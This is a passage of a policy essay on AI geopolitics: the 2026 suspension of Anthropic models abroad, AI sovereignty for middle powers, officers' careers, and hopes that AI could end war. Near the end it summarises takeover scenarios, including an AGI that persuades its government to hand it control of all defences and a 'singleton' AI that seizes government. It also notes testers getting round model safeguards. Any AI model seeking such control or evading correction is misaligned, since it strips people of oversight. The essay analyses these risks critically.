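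The nuclear promise passes this test, because a government gains little by letting a machine launch its missiles, but the broad version of the Shenzhen promise fails it. Each side would have the strongest reason to break that promise in battle, where it would matter most, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that chooses its own target can keep fighting after the link fails. An inspector who examined the drone could not be sure whether it would choose its own targets in a war, since a software update could change that overnight.

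An incident channel can be useful without inspections. An essay hosted by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack as AI becomes more autonomous. For example, if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers, and a quick call might have prevented retaliation. However, Chinese officials would have to believe the caller, and a government that had attacked deliberately could use the same channel to claim it was an accident.

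A channel also helps only if both governments use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It could treat the AI channel the same way after another round of chip restrictions.

Sharing methods for testing AI models is more delicate. Both countries want to know whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and sharing a good test for this would help both without giving either an advantage. But a test of hacking ability also measures a model's military usefulness, so each side is likely to keep its best results to itself.

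Limits on the most capable models would be the hardest to agree on. China would have to stop while it was behind, and the United States would have to give up a lead that its leaders consider vital. Chip controls offer Washington another way to slow China's progress, without inspectors, concessions or Chinese consent. They also give Beijing more reason to suspect that any proposal for a joint limit is meant to keep China behind. Gromyko had a similar suspicion about Baruch's plan in 1946.

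## States that depend on foreign AI

China and the United States can bargain with each other over AI because each has leading companies that the other would like to slow down. Almost no other country has such companies. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier models at about 90%. If the dominance argument is right, the rest of the world will lose out even if it stays neutral between them. Other countries can also lose AI they already use, as happened in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

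### Reactions to the June suspension

Two days later, on his way to a G7 summit in Evian, France, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the suspension but said that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). South Korea's science ministry met on 15 June to discuss countermeasures. According to Shin (2026), in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership*, Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing, a security coalition built around Mythos.

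France went furthest. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American company Palantir's data tools with those of the French firm ChapsVision. He also promised €655 million of new public money for French AI, according to AFP's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). About a million civil servants would get a chatbot built on models from Mistral, France's leading AI company.

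Lecornu cited the loss of Anthropic's models as a reason to drop Palantir, which had announced a three-year renewal of its contract, according to ICT Business' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push*. But the suspension probably changed the timing of these decisions more than their content, because the chatbot had already been through a trial and governments rarely plan a programme of that size in four days. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, similarly pointed to an existing target of quadrupling his country's AI capacity by 2030, according to Davies (2026) in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*.

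At Evian the other G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", the policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026). They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI that might disappear at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The US government exempted some trusted partners before it lifted the order, but the allies regained access to Fable 5 without a public guarantee that they would keep it.

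Most of these officials were reacting to a recent event and worried mainly about losing a useful product. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, came closest to the military prediction when he called AI the "fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). His examples were drones and cyber security, which armies already use.

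### How dependence works

A customer of a frontier model sends requests to computers that the developer controls, so a government can cut off millions of users with one letter to the developer. Businesses that used Fable through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a government can restore access selectively, in return for favours such as limits on cooperation with China.

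Attackers keep most of their tools in the meantime. They can use stolen or disguised accounts, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A country might therefore lose its best defensive AI while still facing attacks that use AI nearly as capable.

How much this matters depends on the gap between open and closed models. In July, British and American government testers gave the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved attacking flaws in a widely used piece of software. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 tasks and Kimi on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

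Woodward and Rogoyski assume that access to the best models is becoming essential to national cyber defence. They give weaker evidence for this than for how easily a state can lose access. They acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software, and they describe no attack that succeeded because of the 18-day suspension. Their paper has not been peer reviewed and generalises from one episode.

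*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), finished before the suspension, defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. In the paper's model, rising demand for AI creates shortages of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. A country that invests early enough can keep growing, but building power stations and training researchers takes years, and one missing input can leave the others idle. A rival can make the shortages worse through sabotage, economic pressure or military attack.

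Clancy and Naugle propose measuring sovereignty as the share of a country's AI computing power, and of its frontier models, that comes from its own sources. If a country that gets 20% of its computing power at home loses the rest, its sovereignty rises from 0.2 to 1 even though its computing power falls by four-fifths. A government that pursued the ratio alone could therefore make itself weaker, so Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately.

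The model assumes that one broad category, "agentic AI", can stand for all kinds of AI, that AI becomes an instrument of national power, and that states may use diplomatic, economic and military means to control access to it. The June order fits the third assumption. But Clancy and Naugle have drawn a diagram of causes and have not yet run a simulation or tested it against data. Governments can use the diagram to look for bottlenecks, but not to predict whether an arms race will happen or who would win one.

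### Britain: influence through expertise

Britain's public AI supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180. Britain has made itself useful to the companies that build frontier models instead of trying to close this gap. The government mentioned the risk from AGI in its 2021 strategy, and in November 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute to test these companies' models.

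In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They wanted it to focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration. The new name was easier to defend to the US government, which renamed its own institute that June. But in 2026 ministers said the British institute was still studying alignment, the problem of controlling AI itself.

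Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to test both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. Officials used what it learned to advise British companies on their defences. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another member said the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. Lloyd did not address that claim directly. When asked to give the institute legal power to delay dangerous models, she said the existing regulators for each industry were best placed to manage the risks.

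Britain's expertise has given it early warning and a working relationship with American officials, who tested Kimi K3 jointly with the institute. But Britain does not control releases, and its users lost access to Fable along with everyone else. The testing also depends on the companies' consent. A law could require them to submit models, but a developer might respond by launching later in Britain, or not at all.

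Lloyd wanted Britain to gain more leverage by producing "technologies that no one else can do without". The government has set aside £1.1 billion for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips. The Netherlands already has a company that other countries can't do without, ASML, the world's leading maker of machines that print advanced chips. Britain hopes one of its start-ups will become as hard to replace, which could take many years.

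In July a new government under Andy Burnham abolished the science and technology department, which had housed the institute, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. Narayan, still the minister for AI, now attends cabinet. His promotion suggests AI has gained importance, though breaking up the department could make policy harder to coordinate.

### France and the European Union: building at home

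The sums that European governments have announced differ greatly in how firm they are.

| Programme | Amount | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French AI funding | €655 million by 2030 | Public money, announced in June |
| EU InvestAI | €200 billion | Target for investment |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | €422 billion over ten years | Estimate, with financing unconfirmed |

The French sum is the firmest and by far the smallest. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so €655 million, or about $760 million, would buy between 15% and 25% of one, with nothing left for electricity or researchers. The head of France's main business association said the spending was in line with the country's "very limited means". Mistral can raise private money, and in June it was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion, a month after Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single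 round.

With InvestAI, the EU hopes to build four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have slightly fewer than the roughly 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, a single American site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The chips would also be imported, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The later package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but Nolan notes that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

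Falling costs help countries that are behind. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The cost of training a frontier model has meanwhile grown about 3.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, a country that spent a fraction *f* of what the leaders spend on a training run would trail them by roughly

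years behind = log(1/*f*) ÷ log(2.8 × 3.5)

Because 2.8 × 3.5 is close to 10, a country with a tenth of the leaders' budget would be about one year behind, and a country with a hundredth would be about two years behind. If a country's budget stayed fixed while the leaders' budgets kept growing, it would fall roughly six more months behind each year. Cheaper chips would shorten the delay, while a shortage of experienced researchers and the leaders' unpublished methods would lengthen it.

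For a hospital or a tax office, a model that is a year or two old is usually good enough, and nobody abroad can switch it off. Running an existing open-weight model at home is even cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for a country's government and essential services would cost tens of millions of dollars, or a few hundred million at most. For most governments, this is the best protection against another suspension. But it offers little protection if the dominance argument is right and, as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of a year or even months is decisive.

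An independent programme can also win back a partner's cooperation. After Congress cut Britain off from American atomic research in 1946, Britain built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs again. Europe might win similar cooperation by building a frontier model. The comparison is limited, though, because a frontier model is soon out of date, whereas Britain's bombs remained effective however many the Americans built.

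### The United Arab Emirates: paying for access

The Emirates has the money and energy that Europe lacks. Since early 2024 it has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad, nearly 200 times the new French sum. In May 2025 it agreed with the Trump administration to build a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The White House said that the Emirates would also pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

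Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely on think-tank reports for the terms, say that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. In exchange, it can get chips on a scale that few other countries can afford or power. It also has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, to fall back on.

The June order made no exception for the Emirates, so the agreement had secured hardware but not the best models to run on it. The Emirates physically holds the machines, and Washington cannot take them away by sending a letter. But American officials can refuse licences for the next generation of chips, and American companies can withdraw any models they run there.

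Hosting a partner's data centres can also make a country a target in that partner's wars. The Emirates had given the United States its loyalty in exchange for computing power. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran later threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project on the Abu Dhabi campus, but did not carry out the threat. Iran may have chosen the data centres more as American property than as sources of AI, since its list of targets also included American arms makers.

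### Middle powers acting together

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed in June that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants governments and companies to build an open frontier model together, which each country could adapt to its language and values. By the formula above, ten countries that could each afford a hundredth of the leaders' budget would cut their delay from two years to one by combining their money.

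States that built AI together would have to agree on where to put the data centres, who could use them and who could cut off a member. Galileo, Europe's alternative to the American GPS satellites, shows how slow this can be. European governments feared that Washington might deny them GPS in a crisis and approved Galileo's development in 2002, but it offered its first services only in December 2016. The delay did limited harm because satellite navigation changes slowly. If a joint AI project took even three years to start, its plans would be based on outdated models.

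A shared project might also only move the dependence elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A consortium that trained its own model on Nvidia chips would be safe from an order like the one in June, but could still be refused more chips. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that catching up is worth the price if the gap is only a few percentage points. She prefers smaller, more efficient models, and told Nolan that talk of a race "plays into the hands" of the companies that build AI. Her advice makes sense if AI improves gradually, but a sudden leap would leave countries with small models far behind.

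Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent countries negotiate for published rules, advance notice and exemptions for allies. Negotiating would cost far less than building a frontier model. Macron's commercial argument gives these countries some bargaining power, since American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But in June the US government put its security concerns ahead of those sales, and it could break a promise of access for the same reason.

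Under other proposals, middle powers would try to stop the contest instead of joining it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, who described the three doctrines on AI, have also proposed that these countries agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, then put growing economic pressure on the United States and China to accept the same limit. Middle powers have a strong interest in this because they would suffer from any disaster despite having had no say in the risk.

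These states' best leverage is the supply of chips. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines made by the Dutch company ASML, so a few governments could in principle slow every frontier developer at once. The consequences for them would be severe, since Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and the Netherlands would put ASML, its most valuable company, at risk. Washington could also retaliate by withholding the American parts that ASML needs. An embargo would work slowly, because data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. It could delay superintelligence if that is a decade away, but would probably come too late if it is only a year or two off.

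No government had publicly adopted such a plan by the start of December 2026. At Evian, the G7 leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI would affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The suspension had mostly made governments want more AI of their own, and a country that has just paid for its own data centres has less reason to support limits on their use.

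## A threat to military careers or the end of war

A government that pays for its own AI still needs armed forces that will use it. Officers who accept the boldest predictions could conclude that machines will do their work better than they can, or that whoever has superintelligence will be so far ahead that nobody will bother to fight. Officers would lose their jobs either way, but those who fear being replaced have a reason to resist AI, while those who hope for an end to war may want to speed up its development.

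Americans had both reactions to the atomic bomb, and by 1949 the first had cost several people their posts.

### The revolt of the admirals

After 1945, critics of the US Navy called navies obsolete, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy's historical office. President Truman was cutting military spending, so the services were competing for less money. In March 1948 their chiefs met at Key West, Florida, and agreed that the Navy would keep its own aircraft while the Air Force took sole responsibility for strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's cities and industry).

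The Navy still wanted to carry atomic bombs. It planned an aircraft carrier, the *United States*, large enough to launch the heavy planes the bombs then required, and laid the keel on 18 April 1949. Five days later Louis Johnson, who had been defence secretary for less than a month, cancelled the ship. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-078-1*, he consulted neither the navy secretary, John Sullivan, nor the Navy's top admiral, Louis Denfeld.

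The first counterattack hurt the Navy more than the Air Force. Cedric Worth, a civilian assistant in the Navy Department, wrote an anonymous paper alleging that the Air Force had bought the B-36 bomber because of corruption. The House Armed Services Committee investigated the charge in August and found nothing to support it, and Worth admitted to the committee that he had written the paper.

The committee met again from 6 to 21 October to discuss strategy, and heard 36 witnesses, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. By then Truman had announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Admiral Arthur Radford, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and his colleagues argued that the B-36 was too vulnerable to reach its targets and that destroying Soviet cities would not win a war. They said the country would still need ships to control the sea and aircraft to support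 troops. Radford also called the plan to fight a nuclear war cheaply "morally reprehensible", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 078*.

The military objection was sound. In May, a secret study led by an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon, had estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by themselves make it surrender. The moral objection seems less sincere, because the Navy had just tried to build a ship for atomic bombers. Radford became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1953 and supported President Eisenhower's heavy reliance on nuclear weapons. He may have changed his mind, but by then the Navy also had a nuclear role.

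Several people paid for the dispute with their posts:

- Sullivan resigned in anger over the carrier.
- Captain John Crommelin, a prominent naval aviator, twice criticised the merging of the services to the press without permission, and the new navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suspended him.
- Denfeld defended the Navy's position before the committee on 13 October, against the wishes of Matthews and Johnson. Two weeks later they got Truman's approval to remove him.
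- Captain Arleigh Burke ran the office that had gathered much of the Navy's material. Denfeld's successor closed it, although Burke recovered and became the Navy's top admiral in 1955.

General Omar Bradley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accused the Navy's leaders of undermining civilian control of the military. Time magazine's coverage was more sympathetic, and treated their testimony as more than the complaint of a proud service reduced to "a second line of defense". The admirals were defending both their careers and their honest view of war, and they probably could not have separated the two. They had risen by commanding fleets, and had learned from the war in the Pacific that fleets won wars.

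The quarrel faded after the Korean War began in June 1950, because Congress tripled military budgets. Carriers also provided much of the early air support for ground troops in the war. The Navy got its giant carrier, the *Forrestal*, in 1955, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thirty Years of Change* (2011). Nuclear weapons also gave the Navy one of its most important jobs, although critics had expected them to make it obsolete. From 1960 it had submarines armed with nuclear missiles, which became the hardest part of the American arsenal to destroy.

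### How promotions decide what a service adopts

Stephen Rosen (1994), a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Winning the Next War* that armed forces do not always prepare for the last war, and that their ability to change depends largely on how they promote people. Senior officers choose who joins them, and they tend to value experience like their own. A young officer who specialises in a new weapon can therefore miss the commands that lead to the top. Ambitious colleagues notice and avoid specialising in it, so the weapon never gains an advocate with authority.

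According to Small Wars Journal's (2025) summary of Rosen's findings, senior officers can break this pattern if they set out a new idea of how their service will fight and also create a path to promotion for the younger officers who take it up. The political scientist Barry Posen gave civilians a larger part, arguing that political leaders force the change and rely on a maverick officer to work out the details.

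Rosen's best-known case is the aircraft carrier. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, came from battleships, and aviators at first resented his appointment, but he knew how to win arguments inside the Navy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), Rosen thought the idea of mobile air bases at sea would have been "futile" if Moffett and his allies had lost the power struggle within the officer corps. In 1926 Congress reserved carrier command for officers qualified in aviation. Ambitious captains, including Ernest King and William Halsey, then learned to fly in middle age. Even so, Rosen counted 24 years from the Navy's first serious consideration of aviation in 1919 to a finished carrier doctrine in 1943.

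King and Halsey were among the admirals who sided with the Navy in 1949. By then the aviators had become the establishment and had their own careers to protect from a newer weapon. Rosen's theory also helps explain why their resistance ended. Once the Navy had nuclear missions, officers could earn promotion by commanding them.

Rosen thought that major military innovation happened mainly in peacetime and often took decades. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko of the Ukrainian army disputes that timescale in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Small units and volunteers had already tried out most of the tactics, and one successful unit became the model for the new branch.

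Zhuiko is right about the speed, but his example supports Rosen's argument about careers. Ukraine's separate drone branch has its own commanders and promotions, so it gives drone specialists a career path like the one Moffett gave the aviators. Ukraine created the branch under threat of destruction, which a peacetime army does not face.

The US Army has created a career field called 49B for officers who specialise in AI, and planned to start choosing them in January 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that applicants with strong technical backgrounds would have an advantage. In June 2025 the Army also commissioned several executives from technology companies such as Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels.

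By Rosen's standard, the important question is whether a 49B officer can become a general. The executives can give advice, but they didn't have to rise through the ranks as a young lieutenant does. The full title of *The Army Built an AI Talent Pipeline*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, includes the phrase "career-killing roadblocks".

Superintelligence would be harder for officers to accept than carriers or drones. Moffett could offer aviators ships to command, and an army that adopts today's AI can offer officers command of units that use it. If a machine surpassed officers at everything, including command, the military would have no comparable career to offer them. The people who run the promotion system would have no professional reason to adopt the machine, so either civilians would have to impose it or fear of a rival would have to overcome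 the officers' reluctance.

### What today's AI means for officers

*AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives the most detailed public estimate of how AI could affect officers' work. SCSP is a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after his national commission on AI ended. It matched 131 Army officer specialties to the closest civilian jobs in O*NET, a Labor Department database that breaks occupations down into activities, and estimated how much of each specialty's daily workload existing AI tools could heavily affect. For infantry and artillery, which have no close civilian equivalent, it also surveyed officers. The table shows some of the results.

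| Specialty | Peacetime workload affected | Wartime workload affected |
|---|---|---|
| Family physician | 64% (highest) | Not given |
| Operations research analyst | About 55% | Not given |
| Lawyer | About 50% | Not given |
| Intelligence officer | About 47% | Not given |
| Logistician | About 45% | Not given |
| Field artillery officer | 33% | 40% |
| Infantry officer | 25% (lowest) | 33% |

The wartime figures are higher because an infantry officer in combat spends less effort on administration and more on finding out what is happening. On SCSP's scale, the importance of identifying objects and events rises from 1.88 in peacetime to 6.35 in war. SCSP adds that wartime tasks are often simpler, which makes them easier for AI. This is doubtful, since a simple task becomes difficult when an enemy is trying to deceive the software. Also, only eight infantry officers and two artillery officers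 supplied the wartime answers, and SCSP recruited its participants on LinkedIn. SCSP calls the results a promising hypothesis.

SCSP expects AI to change how officers work without replacing them, and wants the Army to spend the time AI saves on training for war. The specialties most exposed to AI, such as medicine and law, mostly have good civilian alternatives. Combat officers, who become many of the Army's top commanders, are the least exposed. If Rosen is right about who decides, the officers with the most influence over AI's adoption have little reason yet to fear it.

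*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment on how far military officers trust AI. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran it in October 2023 among senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw future generals and admirals. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equal opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died, and who regulated it. Each officer rated their trust in the technology from one to five for nine combinations of these features, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

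Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for the least precise version and 0.70 for the most precise. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. They also trusted it more under international regulation, which the Trump administration has resisted. Lushenko had expected trust to rise when adversaries used AI too, but he does not list this among the main influences he found. If adversaries' use of AI had little effect, the fear of falling behind may influence politicians more than it increases trust among the officers who would have to use the technology.

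Because Lushenko varied the features at random, he can say which ones caused a change in trust. In an article for Brookings, he notes that earlier surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers mostly described their attitudes. In other work, he has found that officers may support the adoption of AI weapons without trusting them. Both findings suggest that officers are judging a tool on its merits rather than protecting their own position. But none of the nine features he varied was the technology's effect on officers' careers. Lushenko cites Rosen to explain why officers might distrust a technology that threatens their service's culture, but his experiment could not test that explanation.

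What people say about trust may also differ from what they do. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 to identify a target, then offered them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less likely to follow the algorithm blindly or reject it without good reason than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it, and fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey.

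Neither SCSP nor Lushenko measured how officers react to the prospect of superintelligence. SCSP looked at tools that already exist, and the officers in Lushenko's study judged a technology that helped a human army fight. An officer could trust such a technology and still resist one that made officers unnecessary.

### Weapons to end all wars

The hope that a weapon might end war is much older than AI. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in 1892 that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses would. He thought that once two armies could destroy each other in a second, civilised nations would recoil and disband their troops. In 1917, when pilots had been bombing cities for more than two years, Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

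The Polish banker Ivan Bloch made a more careful case in the 1890s. He predicted that modern rifles and artillery would force armies into trenches and that a war between great powers would ruin the societies that fought it. The First World War proved him largely right about the fighting, but wrong in expecting governments to see the danger and stay out. Even when a weapon would make war disastrous for everyone, leaders may not believe it, especially if each side expects to win quickly.

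Bernard Brodie, an American political scientist, gave stronger reasons for the argument in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). One atomic bomb could destroy a city, and he saw no prospect of an adequate defence. Once an enemy had enough bombs to destroy a country's cities, that country would therefore gain little from having more bombs than the enemy. It could protect itself only by making sure it could strike back after an attack. Brodie wrote that the American military's main purpose had been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

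Brodie did not predict the end of war or of military careers. He expected officers to keep their jobs, but to succeed by never having to use their most powerful weapons. He was right that such jobs would exist, and missile submarine crews have held them since 1960. Smaller powers continued to fight wars, and the United States and China fought each other in Korea within five years of his book. But no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war, which is much closer to what Nobel hoped for than what followed the invention of dynamite.

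Nobel and Brodie both imagined a world in which each side could destroy the other. In the dominance argument for AI, one side could disarm everyone else, so peace would depend on how the winner behaved instead of on a shared fear.

### How AI might end war

AI could make fighting pointless in two ways. One country might become so strong that nobody would challenge it, as Bertrand Russell expected of an alliance that had the only atomic bombs. Or several countries might have an AI system enforce their agreements, so that none of them could gain by breaking one.

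James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, has a theory of war that helps to test both ideas. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he pointed out that war destroys things, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight because each hides its strength or because neither can trust the other to keep a promise.

Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

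Now suppose that one country's AI raises its chance of winning to 95%. It expects 95 − 10 = 85 from a war and would concede at most 15 to avoid one. Its rival expects to lose by fighting (5 − 10 = −5) and would accept almost any offer. If AI also reduces the stronger country's losses from fighting from 10 to 1, it would concede at most 6.

Dominance can therefore prevent a war, but the weaker country gives up most of what it would have fought for. The result could be peace or subjection, depending on how the stronger country chooses to behave, and nothing in this reasoning implies that it will be generous. In 1795 Immanuel Kant wrote that rule by one power over all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. A ruler with superintelligent police might prevent the collapse, and the despotism would then last.

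The transition is dangerous for the same reason. In the example, the weaker country expects 40 from fighting today but no more than 15 once its rival has the new AI. It has good reason to attack first, unless it believes a promise that it will still get at least 40 later. The stronger country may promise this sincerely, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was dominant. The example leaves out nuclear weapons, which would make an early attack much more harmful to the attacker but would also make dominance harder to achieve.

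An AI enforcer is meant to solve this problem. At its best, it could inspect every country's military and computing sites, report violations without revealing other secrets, and impose penalties that no government could veto. Such an enforcer would resemble the international authority in the Baruch Plan, with a machine in place of the officials. It would help with both of Fearon's causes of war, since it would measure each side's strength and make promises binding.

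But someone has to build the enforcer, and if one country trains it, the others have to trust a system they cannot fully check. The Pentagon already does this with the models it buys, but a hostile government would be far more suspicious than a customer. A country that could switch the enforcer off would still be the dominant power, yet if nobody could, people would have no way to correct its mistakes. The enforcer would also have to be working before anyone gained a decisive lead, so rivals would have to agree on it while each still hoped to win.

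Such a system would also have to use force, at least as a last resort. An army that answered to it would be closer to a police force, and could protect a dictator from a popular revolt as easily as a small country from invasion. If the system only stopped wars between states, governments would remain free to use violence against their own people. To stop violence inside states as well, it would need criteria for deciding which rebellions are justified.

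In a narrower and more plausible version, several governments could use AI to monitor one treaty, such as a limit on data centres, while human inspectors checked the AI's findings and each country kept the right to leave. This might prevent some wars, but it would not make war obsolete, because any country could leave the treaty and rearm.

### Military writers on superintelligence

Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer, has taken both possibilities seriously. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) is mainly about the first. Armies now prefer to have a person approve each important action by a machine. In the next stage, the machine acts and a person supervises. Eventually people would be too slow even to supervise, and he thought they might have to leave the battlefield altogether. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like whale song to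 a computer. Zweibelson complained that militaries prefer to get faster at winning "yesterday's war", which is similar to Rosen's complaint about promotions.

In 2023 Zweibelson thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was decades away, if it was possible at all. By February 2026, in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, he expected it within ten years. His focus had also shifted from the end of soldiering to the end of war. He drew on the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who used the word "eschatological" for beliefs that a final battle will settle everything. Zweibelson suggests that AGI could bring about such a battle, which would end people's ability to wage war.

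He does not expect this to be pleasant. In the story that opens his article, an American AGI in 2030 persuades the government to give it control of all defences by arguing that only it can stop a Chinese attack. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI judges this a threat and responds. Neither system is allowed to harm people directly, so they destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century. The story follows the logic of Fearon's model, because the Chinese system acts before the American one can use its new advantage.

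Zweibelson thinks that a human government might reason the same way, and that AGI may be the only emerging threat that could lead some states to justify a nuclear first strike. If one AI did win, he expects it to take over government and remove its competitors. He calls such an AI a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term, though Bostrom's definition also covers a world government run by people. People would be so much less intelligent than the AI ruling them that they could not tell whether it was protecting, deceiving or imprisoning them.

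This is the best answer in the military literature to the hope that an AI enforcer would bring peace, because it applies even if the enforcer appears to work. His claims about how an AGI would win a war are weaker. He writes that no country could build a defence against it, but he offers no evidence on how it would find submarines or build weapons. He also wants the United States to win the race while avoiding the dangers any winner would face, but racing faster leaves less time to work on avoiding them.

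Major Kyle Hopkins of the US Army reached a more conventional conclusion in *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a master's thesis at the Army's staff college in which he asked how an adversary might use superintelligence against the United States. He judged superintelligence an "extreme risk" to future operations in the medium term, and possibly sooner. He saw it as a potential sixth revolution in Western warfare, after the modern state, mass politics, the industrial revolution, the First World War and nuclear weapons. He considered futures including a race, a conflict that superintelligence intensifies, and a cold war between equals.

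Hopkins writes that the earlier revolutions gave their leaders an advantage only until others caught up. Superintelligence would have to prevent others from catching up to end war by dominance, and in his scenario of a cold war between equals, they do catch up. The Army trained Hopkins to plan against threats, and his thesis treats superintelligence as another threat, although he lists tactical command among the things it could do. The views in the thesis are his own, which the college requires anyone citing it to state.

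Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan worried more about who would build superintelligence. In about 2017, while a student at the Army War College, he predicted in its online journal, War Room, that superintelligence would come from a company whose interests differed from the country's, and that it could wipe out humanity without malice. He wanted a national strategy that defined the risk, shaped how people used AI and prepared for a hostile system. He was right that companies would lead. He also thought the United States was very unlikely to be able to suppress the basic technology or redirect research. The order against Fable 5 is consistent with this view, because it stopped people from using a model but did not stop the research behind it.

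Hopkins and Sullivan wrote about a danger to their country, not to their own careers, and neither offered superintelligence as a route to peace. In China, Chen Hanghui came closer to describing a threat to military careers when he wrote of combat too fast for people to follow. None of these writers clearly states either reaction first-hand. Officers may still have such thoughts, but one who feared for the profession would have good reason not to publish the fear, because it would look like self-interest, as it did in 1949. Lushenko removed names from his data and let officers explain their answers freely. A similar survey could ask officers directly what they would do about a machine that could replace them.
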